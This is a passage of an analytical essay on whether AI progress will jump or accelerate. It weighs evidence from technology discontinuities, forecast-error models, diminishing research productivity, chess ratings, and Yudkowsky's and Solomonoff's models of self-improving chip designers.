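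AlexNet, the image-recognition program that in 2012 persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously, is a common example of a sudden advance in AI. AI Impacts examined it and did not find a large, clear jump.

### From a list of jumps to a frequency

The share of all technologies that jump is probably lower than the roughly one quarter suggested by ten jumps in 38 trends. Grace's group said it chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, and two of the ten jumps belong to the same trend.

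The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's article on the history of technology. He judged, without a fixed numerical threshold, that 12 of them (24%) had undergone a big discontinuity. His list is less skewed, though an encyclopedia probably favours dramatic inventions too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, before allowing for the chance that his own reasoning was wrong.

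Even a 24% risk over a technology's whole history comes to less than 3% for any particular decade, if it is spread evenly over a century of development. A forecast of sudden takeoff usually requires the jump to happen at about the time AI takes over AI research. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky for a later conversation, made this point against Yudkowsky. Shulman expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI improved its own hardware and software. He thought a huge leap from one new algorithm at exactly that moment would be a separate miracle, and that a forecast requiring it should lose a lot of probability.

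The penalty would be smaller if the leap were what made AI capable of doing the research, because the two events would then have a reason to occur together. A forecaster would still have to explain why this leap should be so large when large leaps are uncommon in other technologies.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether the other technologies are relevant. He saw no reason why the history of bridges should affect whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason like a scientist on modest hardware, which is a fact about computation. Cotra replied that the study is about how often one clever idea makes something much better when people are putting a lot of resources into improving it, and that this doesn't require bridges to closely resemble AI. This is a reasonable defence of the reference class, but it supports only a starting estimate. Detailed knowledge of a technology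 can override that estimate, as knowledge of nuclear physics would have done before 1945.

### How far ordinary trends wander

Forecasts can go badly wrong without any jump, because small surprises add up. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, measured how much. They began with cost histories for 66 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically clear decline. They modelled each as a random walk with drift:

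y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t + 1)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change per year), and n is a random shock. In this model, cost after a bad year keeps falling at the usual average rate from its new level, rather than returning to its old trend line.

To make a forecast, one estimates the drift from the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. If the yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast error is

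σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The variance of the forecast error has two parts. The first comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the drift, which adds the same error to every year of the forecast. This second part grows with the square of the horizon, so it dominates in long forecasts, especially when the record is short.

Suppose a cost has been falling by about 10% a year, as the cost of solar panels has, with yearly shocks of about 15% and 30 years of data. The model then gives these forecasts, as a percentage of today's cost:

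| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with a two-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 to 105 |
| 5 | 61 | 42 to 87 |
| 10 | 37 | 21 to 64 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 to 32 |

After ten years the cost is very likely to be lower, but the range is wide, from about 4.5 to 15.5 years' worth of progress at the old rate. With only five years of data, the ten-year range widens to between 16% and 84% of today's cost. Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, which in this example would widen the ten-year range by about another third.

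They tested the model on past data. For each year in a technology's record, they used only the previous five years to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with what had happened. After they adjusted for the carry-over and each technology's volatility, the errors for very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution. This is good evidence that a forecaster can extend a cost trend for a decade and give a realistic estimate of how wrong the result may be.

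The evidence has several limits. Dropping the technologies without a clear decline removed some of the cases in which progress was hardest to see. Most of the records cover only a few decades, too short to reveal a break that happens once a century. The model also assumes that the true drift is constant, so its error bands reflect uncertainty about the slope but not the possibility that the slope will change, as it could if AI contributes to its own research.

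### Choosing the measure afterwards

Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical example of a jump, but only on some measures. AI Impacts estimated that the first bombs were equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive energy per unit of weight. It found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost was weak.

Yudkowsky took this as a warning that nothing will ever count as a jump if gradualists can choose the measure after the event. In his conversation with Christiano and colleagues about prototypes, he said that someone could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, for instance by plotting destruction relative to the whole industry's spending.

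Christiano conceded that the atomic bomb was closer to a jump than almost any other technology. But the Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought that with a few more years and a similar amount of further spending, nuclear weapons would have offered significantly, but not absurdly, more destruction per dollar.

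Cost per unit of destruction matters for predicting how quickly a technology will spread through an economy. Yudkowsky's worry is closer to whether one project could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The power of a single bomb matters more to that question, so a smooth cost curve would not settle it.

The sharpest dispute over choosing a measure with hindsight concerned the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players, to widespread surprise. Christiano argued that it was not far off trend, because Go programs had improved since 1980 by about one stone a year (a stone is the usual unit of handicap between players). He put AlphaGo's self-taught successor further ahead of the trend, by about five or six years. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a "hindsightful metric" that made the past look predictable,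 and proposed using Elo ratings instead, which are calculated from game results.

Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He then calculated the progress in Elo ratings. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years' progress in roughly five. After allowing for extra computing power and flaws in the ratings, he estimated that it was about ten years ahead of the trend, just enough to count as a jump by AI Impacts' lowest standard. The original measure was chosen in good faith, but switching to Elo roughly doubled the apparent lead over the trend.

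He thought Go was different because individual programmers or small teams had done most of the work before DeepMind, so a large laboratory could easily leap ahead. He expected such leaps to become rarer as a field attracted more money.

Christiano's more general answer is to choose a measure that many people are already trying hard to improve, which is a rule anyone can apply beforehand. Cotra explained for him, in the later conversation with Christiano and colleagues, that cost per mile travelled qualifies, whereas height flown did not before aeroplanes because hardly anybody was trying to increase it. This rule answers the charge of hindsight for established tasks, but it works less well when an invention creates a new use that nobody has measured. Christiano expected many disputes to end there, with Yudkowsky pointing to the lack of any earlier trend and Christiano replying that nobody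 had kept a record because the task was not worth much.

Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea achieved more than quadrupling spending on computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 network design on which modern language models are built. Christiano looked up the original results and found that it had matched earlier systems with about 100 times less computing power in English-to-German translation and about 10 times less in English-to-French. Machine translation was an established task with established tests. He accepted that the result counted against his view, but maintained that such gains would shrink as the field grew.

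Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for predictions that would distinguish their views. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought that a proof coming first would fit his view better, but he put the chance of a proof within about five years at 40%. The hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, when world growth was still far below 7%.

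Christiano and Yudkowsky had made a firmer bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that he gave AI an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025 and that Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that systems from both companies reached the gold-medal standard in time.

Both outcomes favour Yudkowsky, though he had not been confident of either. They show that AI advanced faster than Christiano expected, and that its achievements in mathematics were well ahead of its effect on the economy. Neither shows that ability jumped, since smooth but faster progress would also have produced these results early.

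### Jumps and bends

The record suggests that large jumps are rare in measures that many people are already working to improve, with a chance of probably no more than a few per cent per decade. Jumps are more likely for single features, for tasks with an all-or-nothing threshold and in fields with few competitors. These estimates are rough because they depend on how people chose the cases and what they counted as a jump.

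Changes of slope are more common. AI Impacts found that growth rates changed sharply in many of the trends it studied, often around the time of a jump. The slope can also change without a jump. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, so once it overtakes, the best available performance rises faster than before. Not every new approach has this effect. Chipmakers replaced one technique after another for decades while Moore's law held roughly steady, although it took more and more researchers to keep it going. Neither study reports how often slopes change, but anyone extending a curve over several decades should allow for at least one change.

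Smooth progress is compatible with an intelligence explosion, and Christiano's own forecast includes both. In one version, AI's output doubles every year for several years, then AI takes over the research and the next two doublings take six months and three months. He expects AI to take over when AI-driven progress is about as fast as human-driven progress, so growth doesn't jump at that point but accelerates quickly afterwards.

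The main benefit of gradual progress would be warning. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to complete a takeoff alone in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about the gap between them. Christiano guessed that the time required might halve every year, which would make the gap about 13 years, or less if AI sped up the research along the way. Yudkowsky expected AI to cross a threshold from being unable to improve itself to doing so very fast, which could leave almost no gap.

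## The case that research returns diminish

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to speed up its own development, but they disagreed about how suddenly. Other people doubt that it will, because they expect diminishing returns to outweigh whatever AI adds to research.

### Measuring research productivity

The best-known measurements come from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*; the *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2020. They define

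research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate is a percentage, so the measure tracks how much research it takes to keep something growing at a given pace. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the average income of university graduates. This includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth for ever. The economists found it falling in almost every case they examined:

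| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
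| Breast cancer survival (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Moore's law is the clearest example of diminishing returns to research. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. In the economy as a whole, research productivity (economic growth per unit of research effort) halved about every 13 years. Most of that decline comes from growth in research effort, and slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

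The pattern in medicine is less regular. Research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, when each published clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. Ideas in a field can therefore get easier to find before they get harder.

The measured decline in research productivity depends on whose research spending is counted. For chips, it ranges from 8-fold on the most conservative measure to about 350-fold for Intel alone. A critic at Nintil suggested that some companies may have become worse at research. Intel is a poor guide because it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and was bound to grow. For crops, according to an OECD essay, broader measures of American farm technology have also slowed, and changes in climate or pests do not easily explain the slowdown. The decline is therefore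 well supported, though its exact size is not. It is a decline in the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces, and Bloom and colleagues remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad applied this evidence to AI in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that sustained acceleration would then make machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, a gap about as large as the one between people and mice.

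The claim that AI will cause a growth takeoff is unusual enough to start with a low probability, so its defenders need strong evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough. How unusual the claim looks depends on which past cases it is compared with. Sustained acceleration is rare among individual technologies, but the claim will seem less strange to someone who starts from the long history of world output.

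**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, leaving the deeper and warier ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He also cites the 18-fold figure for chips. This argument relies on historical curves. He concedes that part of the decline may be specific to humans, who must learn more and more before they can contribute, a task at which AI excels. But he considers the depletion of easy ideas "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers would face it too.

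**Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This argument doesn't depend on a historical growth curve, but applying it requires an estimate of how much of AI research cannot be sped up. Even a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic.

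**Physical limits.** The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, denser chips are hard to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet obstacles like these eventually. The argument is mainly from physics and engineering, with Moore's law as the illustration. It shows that growth must slow at some point, but gives little indication of how far AI could get before then.

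**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each, exponential growth in computing power accompanied only linear gains in performance. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. This argument, too, depends on historical curves, as well as on the units in which people measured performance.

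Thorstad demands strong evidence from his opponents. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and pointed to the difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers only one point, early in the history of computing, and cannot show what happens along the rest of the curve. The records of drug and chip research cover a much longer stretch. But people did all of that research, so the records don't cover the disputed part of the curve either, where the designers are more intelligent than people.

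He also qualifies his conclusion, writing that diminishing productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Most of his argument is compatible with an intelligence explosion that raises AI well above human level and then stalls.

### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

Thorstad compares ideas to fish in a pond, where the ones that remain are harder to catch. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, had proposed a related mechanism called the complexity brake, in which further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an Am I Stronger Yet? essay from when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes how this might work in engineering. As a system becomes more complicated and finely tuned, each change takes more effort, has less effect and is more likely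 to interfere with earlier improvements.

One piece of evidence in a summary of Allen's argument is that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since. This is weak support, because patent counts don't measure the value of the patents, and because American income per person has grown exponentially at a fairly steady rate since 1870 despite the decline in patents per person.

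*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes that summary and updates the idea. Lambert agrees that AI models are becoming central to their own development. But he thinks a fast takeoff would require the self-improvement loop to run without people, yield more in each round than in the last, and stay as efficient as it grew. He expects friction to prevent all three, and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

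Lambert thinks one source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can lower a model's error on a test by trying many small changes. But a better score does not always make a model more useful, and the best human researchers balance many measures at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1–3% of performance.

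Lambert also doubts that thousands of AI agents could work usefully on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can direct thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people in companies decide which projects get computing power, and he thinks they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to an isolated AI.

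Lambert trains models, but these are his judgements, and he gives no measurements of how much is lost at each step. Some of the friction also comes from people. If the limit is how many tasks a person can invent, an AI that invents good tasks would relax it. Lambert expects AI managers to hit the same limit soon, but he is predicting the behavior of systems more capable than the ones he was using. His forecast is still ambitious, since he thinks lossy self-improvement might produce AI able to replace most remote workers.

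### How AI researchers divide

Lambert's doubts are common among AI researchers, but outright dismissal is uncommon. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Sixteen expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

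Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since generating ideas in bulk is easy.

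Each camp offered reasons for the disagreement. Company researchers said they had seen earlier predictions of limits fail first-hand. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that they remember decades of broken promises, while sceptics noted that companies need to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, so self-selection may explain part of the division.

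The numbers are a rough guide at best. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose them partly through personal contacts, and used an AI model to sort the answers into some of the categories. They also defined an intelligence explosion to participants as exponential growth in capabilities that eventually sustains itself. Some who accepted this might reject the stronger claim that the percentage growth rate will itself rise.

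### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Chess illustrates the claim that intelligence lags behind its inputs. In a series of posts for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, in January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. He used the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should take 64% of the game points between them. The programs' ratings rose almost linearly, by about 50 Elo points a year, while their inputs grew exponentially, with computing power increasing by about 60% a year and algorithms improving at a similar pace.

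Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. If a machine of intelligence I improves its successor at a rate proportional to the logarithm of I, then intelligence after time T grows roughly as T log T. This is only slightly faster than linear growth, so there would be no intelligence explosion. Felten found this assumption plausible but did not claim to know it was true, and he concluded that people who believe in an explosion have to show that machine design works differently.

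Some readers objected to the scale. Ord answers similar claims the same way, arguing that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths on this measure, so a gain of 50 Elo points multiplies strength by about 1.33. The same straight line is then exponential growth in strength of 33% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. Over thirty years, a program's odds against a fixed opponent improve more than 5,000-fold.

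In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten granted that the two scales make identical predictions, and that anyone can turn linear growth into exponential growth by changing the units. He defended Elo as the natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. Those are good reasons to use Elo for ranking people, but they have no bearing on how much faster a better designer improves machines, which is what matters for a takeoff. In his next post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten called the numerical measurement of intelligence "fraught with complexity".

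Returns still diminish on the new scale, but much more slowly than if strength grew with the logarithm of computing power. If computing power grew by 60% a year and strength by 33%, each doubling of computing power went with only about 50% more strength. Hardware accounted for only part of that gain, because better algorithms also contributed.

Felten also assumed that the designer's ability sets the absolute size of each improvement, which gives nearly linear growth. If it sets the percentage improvement instead, the equation becomes dI/dt = I log I, and Ord shows that growth is then faster than exponential. We cannot tell from the chess record which assumption applies to machine design.

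Felten's point that chess has a ceiling close to the best current play still holds if skill is measured in different units. Nobody can play better than perfectly, and he cited an estimate that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3,600, when the best programs were already at 3,400 or 3,500. Chess does not help to answer whether AI research also has a ceiling nearby.

Thorstad's version of the argument faces the same difficulty. He challenged his opponents to supply a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. The odds scale shows such growth for chess, and Ord notes that the length of the computer tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has also grown exponentially in recent years. Ord warns that such measures can mislead too. He concludes that it is unclear whether progress is linear or exponential, which means neither side can rely on just the measure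 that favours it.

### From diminishing returns to no explosion

The research-productivity figures are stronger evidence, because they compare growth with the research it took. But progress need not slow even if returns keep diminishing. In every row of the table except cotton, research became less productive while progress continued, usually at a fairly steady percentage rate, because people did more research.

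Bloom and colleagues describe this with an equation:

growth rate of A = αA^(−β) × S

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how steeply returns fall. Each time A doubles, the same percentage growth takes 2^β times as much research. To keep A growing at a constant rate, research has to grow β times as fast as A. Chip density grew at 35% a year while research grew at about 7%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole American economy, β is 3.4.

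Chips have the lowest β of any field in which the economists found returns falling, although they are a favourite example of diminishing returns and Thorstad relies on them. Each doubling of chip density made the next only about 15% harder. The total increase in difficulty reached 18-fold because there were more than twenty doublings. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity made the next about ten times harder. With other wage series, Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) gives a β of about 2.5 for the economy, which makes each doubling nearly six times harder than the last, while the value for chips stays at 0.2.

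Now suppose that AI does the research, and let A be the efficiency with which it runs. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1 − β), which is the growth equation with p = 2 − β. The table shows what happens to the percentage growth rate once A has risen tenfold:

| β | Research effort fixed | Research effort grows with A | Value of p |
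|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as for chips) | 63% of starting rate | 630% of starting rate | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1 |
| 3.4 (as for the US economy) | 0.04% | 0.4% | −1.4 |

With a fixed research effort, growth slows in every row. Once improvements produce more researchers, the outcome depends on β. If β is below 1, growth accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If it is above 1, growth slows, and at a value like the economy's it nearly stops. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the supply of researchers compounds too. If each round makes ideas 15% harder to find but doubles the number of researchers, ideas still arrive faster each round.

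A sceptic can still question whether research effort would keep pace with A. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a company that makes $10 million worth of goods a year and spends $5 million on a process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so it takes over 16 years to pay for itself. The feedback loop exists, but its returns are too small to accelerate growth. *Am I Stronger Yet?* cites an estimate that staff account for only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, with most of the rest going on hardware. AI researchers that cost nothing would save that 18%, and more efficient software would not by itself build more chips. If experiments need computing power that grows slowly, total research effort will grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

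Lambert's worry about thousands of similar agents fits into the same framework. Ord gives a version of the formula, p = 1 + λ − β, in which λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. With β at 0.2, p stays above 1 unless λ falls below 0.2, which would mean that doubling the number of agents speeds up research by less than 15%. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic therefore has to claim that returns fall steeply enough to outweigh the growth in useful research effort. The figures for chips, corn and cancer don't show whether this is true of AI research, where estimates vary.

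The equation also keeps β constant however far A rises. Diminishing returns can therefore slow progress but never halt it, which Ord points out is a by-product of the simple formula. More flexible equations easily produce a plateau. β could rise as AI approached a physical limit, or fall if researchers found a new approach, as the early gains in cancer research suggest can happen. A low β measured today would therefore support a forecast that self-improvement will begin to accelerate, but would be much weaker evidence about how long the acceleration will last.

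## The case that no past curve applies to self-improving AI

The curves for research productivity, world output and individual technologies all reflect work done by people. Yudkowsky thinks this disqualifies them as forecasts of what AI will do once it improves itself. He argued this to Hanson in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI rising far above everything else within weeks or hours.

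Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both regarded long-term trends as suggestive but weak evidence. However, Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

### A fixed optimiser

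Yudkowsky's argument starts with optimisers, processes that find rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection is one optimiser and the human mind is another. Their products build on one another, so technology can accelerate as each discovery makes others easier. But the optimiser itself hardly changes. The engineers who design today's chips have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. A few innovations, such as sex in evolution, and writing and science in human history, have slightly improved an optimiser, and Yudkowsky thinks progress sped up after each.

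On this view, a historical growth curve plots output against time while the optimiser producing that output stays roughly constant. A self-improving AI would use its output to improve the optimiser. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he was "drawing the wrong graph" and should plot the optimising power put in against the quality of the resulting designs. That relation could stay the same even if the graph against time changed completely.

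He objects to extending a curve past a change in whatever produced it, not to all extrapolation. In 2008 he accepted extending Moore's law to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would be doing the work. He could also believe that the economy would come to double about every seven years if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that showed Moore's law staying on course even after $1,000 could buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied on the spot that superintelligent machines would keep the law going, but Yudkowsky thinks they would break it. Minds running a million times faster than ours would live through a year in 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21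 hours. He doubts that they would still need eighteen months of our time to produce the next generation of chips.

Critics reply that chip design depends on software, machines and scientific culture as well as brains, and that these have all improved. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* argues that Moore's law already includes feedback, because each generation of computers helps to make the next. The number of chip researchers also rose. Past curves therefore reflect some feedback, but none from improvements to the designers' own minds.

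Yudkowsky's answer is that the existing feedback is weak. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He expects the next chips would then take perhaps seventeen months instead of eighteen, and that they might take nineteen with computers from ten years in the past. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on such old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many of them together. Yudkowsky said he was guessing, and neither he nor the commenter had measurements.

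### Chip designers who run on their own chips

The same post turns to a case in which the feedback would be strong, because the chip designers are themselves software and run on the chips they design. It works like the example that Ord credits to Solomonoff, in which each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own time:

| Doubling | Time the designers experience | Calendar time | Total calendar time |
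|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 2 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 10th | 2 years | 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years |
| 20th | 2 years | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years |

The calendar times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, however many doublings there are.

A smooth version shows how this relates to Moore's law. Let y be the research time the designers have experienced and s their speed, starting from 1. Moore's law then becomes s = 2^(y/2). For human designers, y is simply calendar time, so speed grows exponentially. For designers who run on their own chips, y passes at the rate s, which gives

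ds/dt = 0.35s²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, as in Kremer's model of population, and it reaches infinity after about 2.9 years. The historical data on chips cannot show whether Moore's law depends on calendar time or research time, because the two have always been the same for human designers. Yudkowsky prefers research time because chips are produced by engineers' work rather than by the passage of time.

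Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also credits the argument to Solomonoff, but the two-year figure comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky that he quotes. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a growing number of researchers instead of faster ones. He assumed that computing costs halved every four years, and that this rate was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once AI doubled that community, costs would halve in two years. His equation was

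dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + m

Here c is the size of the community, starting at 1, and m is annual spending on AI researchers. If m is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide. The squared term makes growth hyperbolic. Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity in 4.6 years if m is 1, 11.1 years if m is 0.1, and 21.5 years if m is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

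The four-year series assumes, among other things, that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Each doubling of chip density made the next about 15% harder. If the same were true of speed, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last and the series would add up to 4.7 years, so this correction matters little. But if each doubling took twice as much research as the one before, the designers' extra speed would only cancel the extra difficulty, and every doubling would take two years.

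The series also assumes that everything else speeds up along with the designers. By the twentieth doubling, they would have two minutes to design a chip, build the factory and test the result. Yudkowsky stipulates robots and sensors that keep pace. If a tenth of the work could not be sped up at all, no doubling could take less than 2.4 months, and growth would settle into an exponential about ten times as fast as the original. The first ten doublings would take 5.6 years. This would still transform the world, but growth would never become infinite, and its rate would not keep rising.

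Chalmers accepts that physical limits must eventually end the process, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. Yudkowsky also considers a temporary obstacle. If it would have delayed human designers by ten years, it would delay designers running 64 times faster by about two months.

Hanson called the model "extremely stark" in a comment and said it left out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky also thought it unrealistic, mainly because the designers get faster without getting smarter. He had once written an article that used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but by 2010 he had marked it obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, no longer endorsed the argument. The thought experiment is weaker evidence for any particular date than for the claim that a curve can change shape when its output feeds back into research.

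### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky proposed studying returns on cognitive reinvestment instead of a single curve. These returns are the gains in thinking ability that an AI, or a population of AIs, gets by using its existing ability to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron may release others. If each unit of improvement leads to less than one further unit, self-improvement fizzles out. If it leads to slightly more than one, growth continues at a manageable pace, roughly as the world economy has grown. If it leads to much more than one, and quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

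Self-improvement would fizzle if, for example, investing w units of thinking yielded only the natural logarithm of w in extra ability. An AI that invested 1,000 units would gain 6.908. Investing that gain as well would raise the total return only to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing.

He also uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show why a past trend can mislead. As the physicist Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a control rod in steps, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time. Extending that pattern would have meant expecting another plateau, but Fermi understood the physics and correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing after the next step. Each neutron then led to 1.0006 more on average, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

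Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration, not as evidence about AI. *Why AI may not foom* objects that the comparison is little guide to how long each round of self-improvement would take. Self-improvement also doesn't guarantee a rising growth rate. If each round multiplies ability by the same factor and takes the same time, growth is exponential, however fast. For the rate to keep rising, that factor has to increase or the rounds have to get shorter.

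To make the dispute testable, Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as a curve and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. He listed many records that a good model should fit, including the steady rise in chess ratings and the growth of Intel's research spending, which was slower than the growth in its chips' power. Each record carries information about the returns to a particular kind of investment, but he did not think one law covered them all, or that counting how many are exponential would give the odds for AI.

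He expected any smooth curve of increasing difficulty that prevents an explosion to fail this test, because it would wrongly imply that human engineers could make only slower-than-exponential progress. The later figures on research productivity support his expectation for chips, where difficulty rose slowly enough for self-improving designers to accelerate. They contradict it for the American economy as a whole, where returns fell steeply enough to prevent an explosion in the simple model, yet growth stayed roughly exponential because the number of researchers kept rising. His method is sound, but it does not produce the general result he hoped for.

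### Reference class tennis

The argument about returns stems from a disagreement about how to forecast something new. Psychologists call a forecast from similar past cases the outside view. Yudkowsky accepts it for Christmas shopping and software projects, where people are usually too optimistic and new cases closely resemble past ones. When every part of a system is predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket, he would calculate the result directly. For new events with new causes, he recommends a "weak inside view", which means working out how the causes operate and drawing only rough conclusions where the evidence leans heavily one way. With this method, he can say that AI research should speed up when AI does it, but not by how much.

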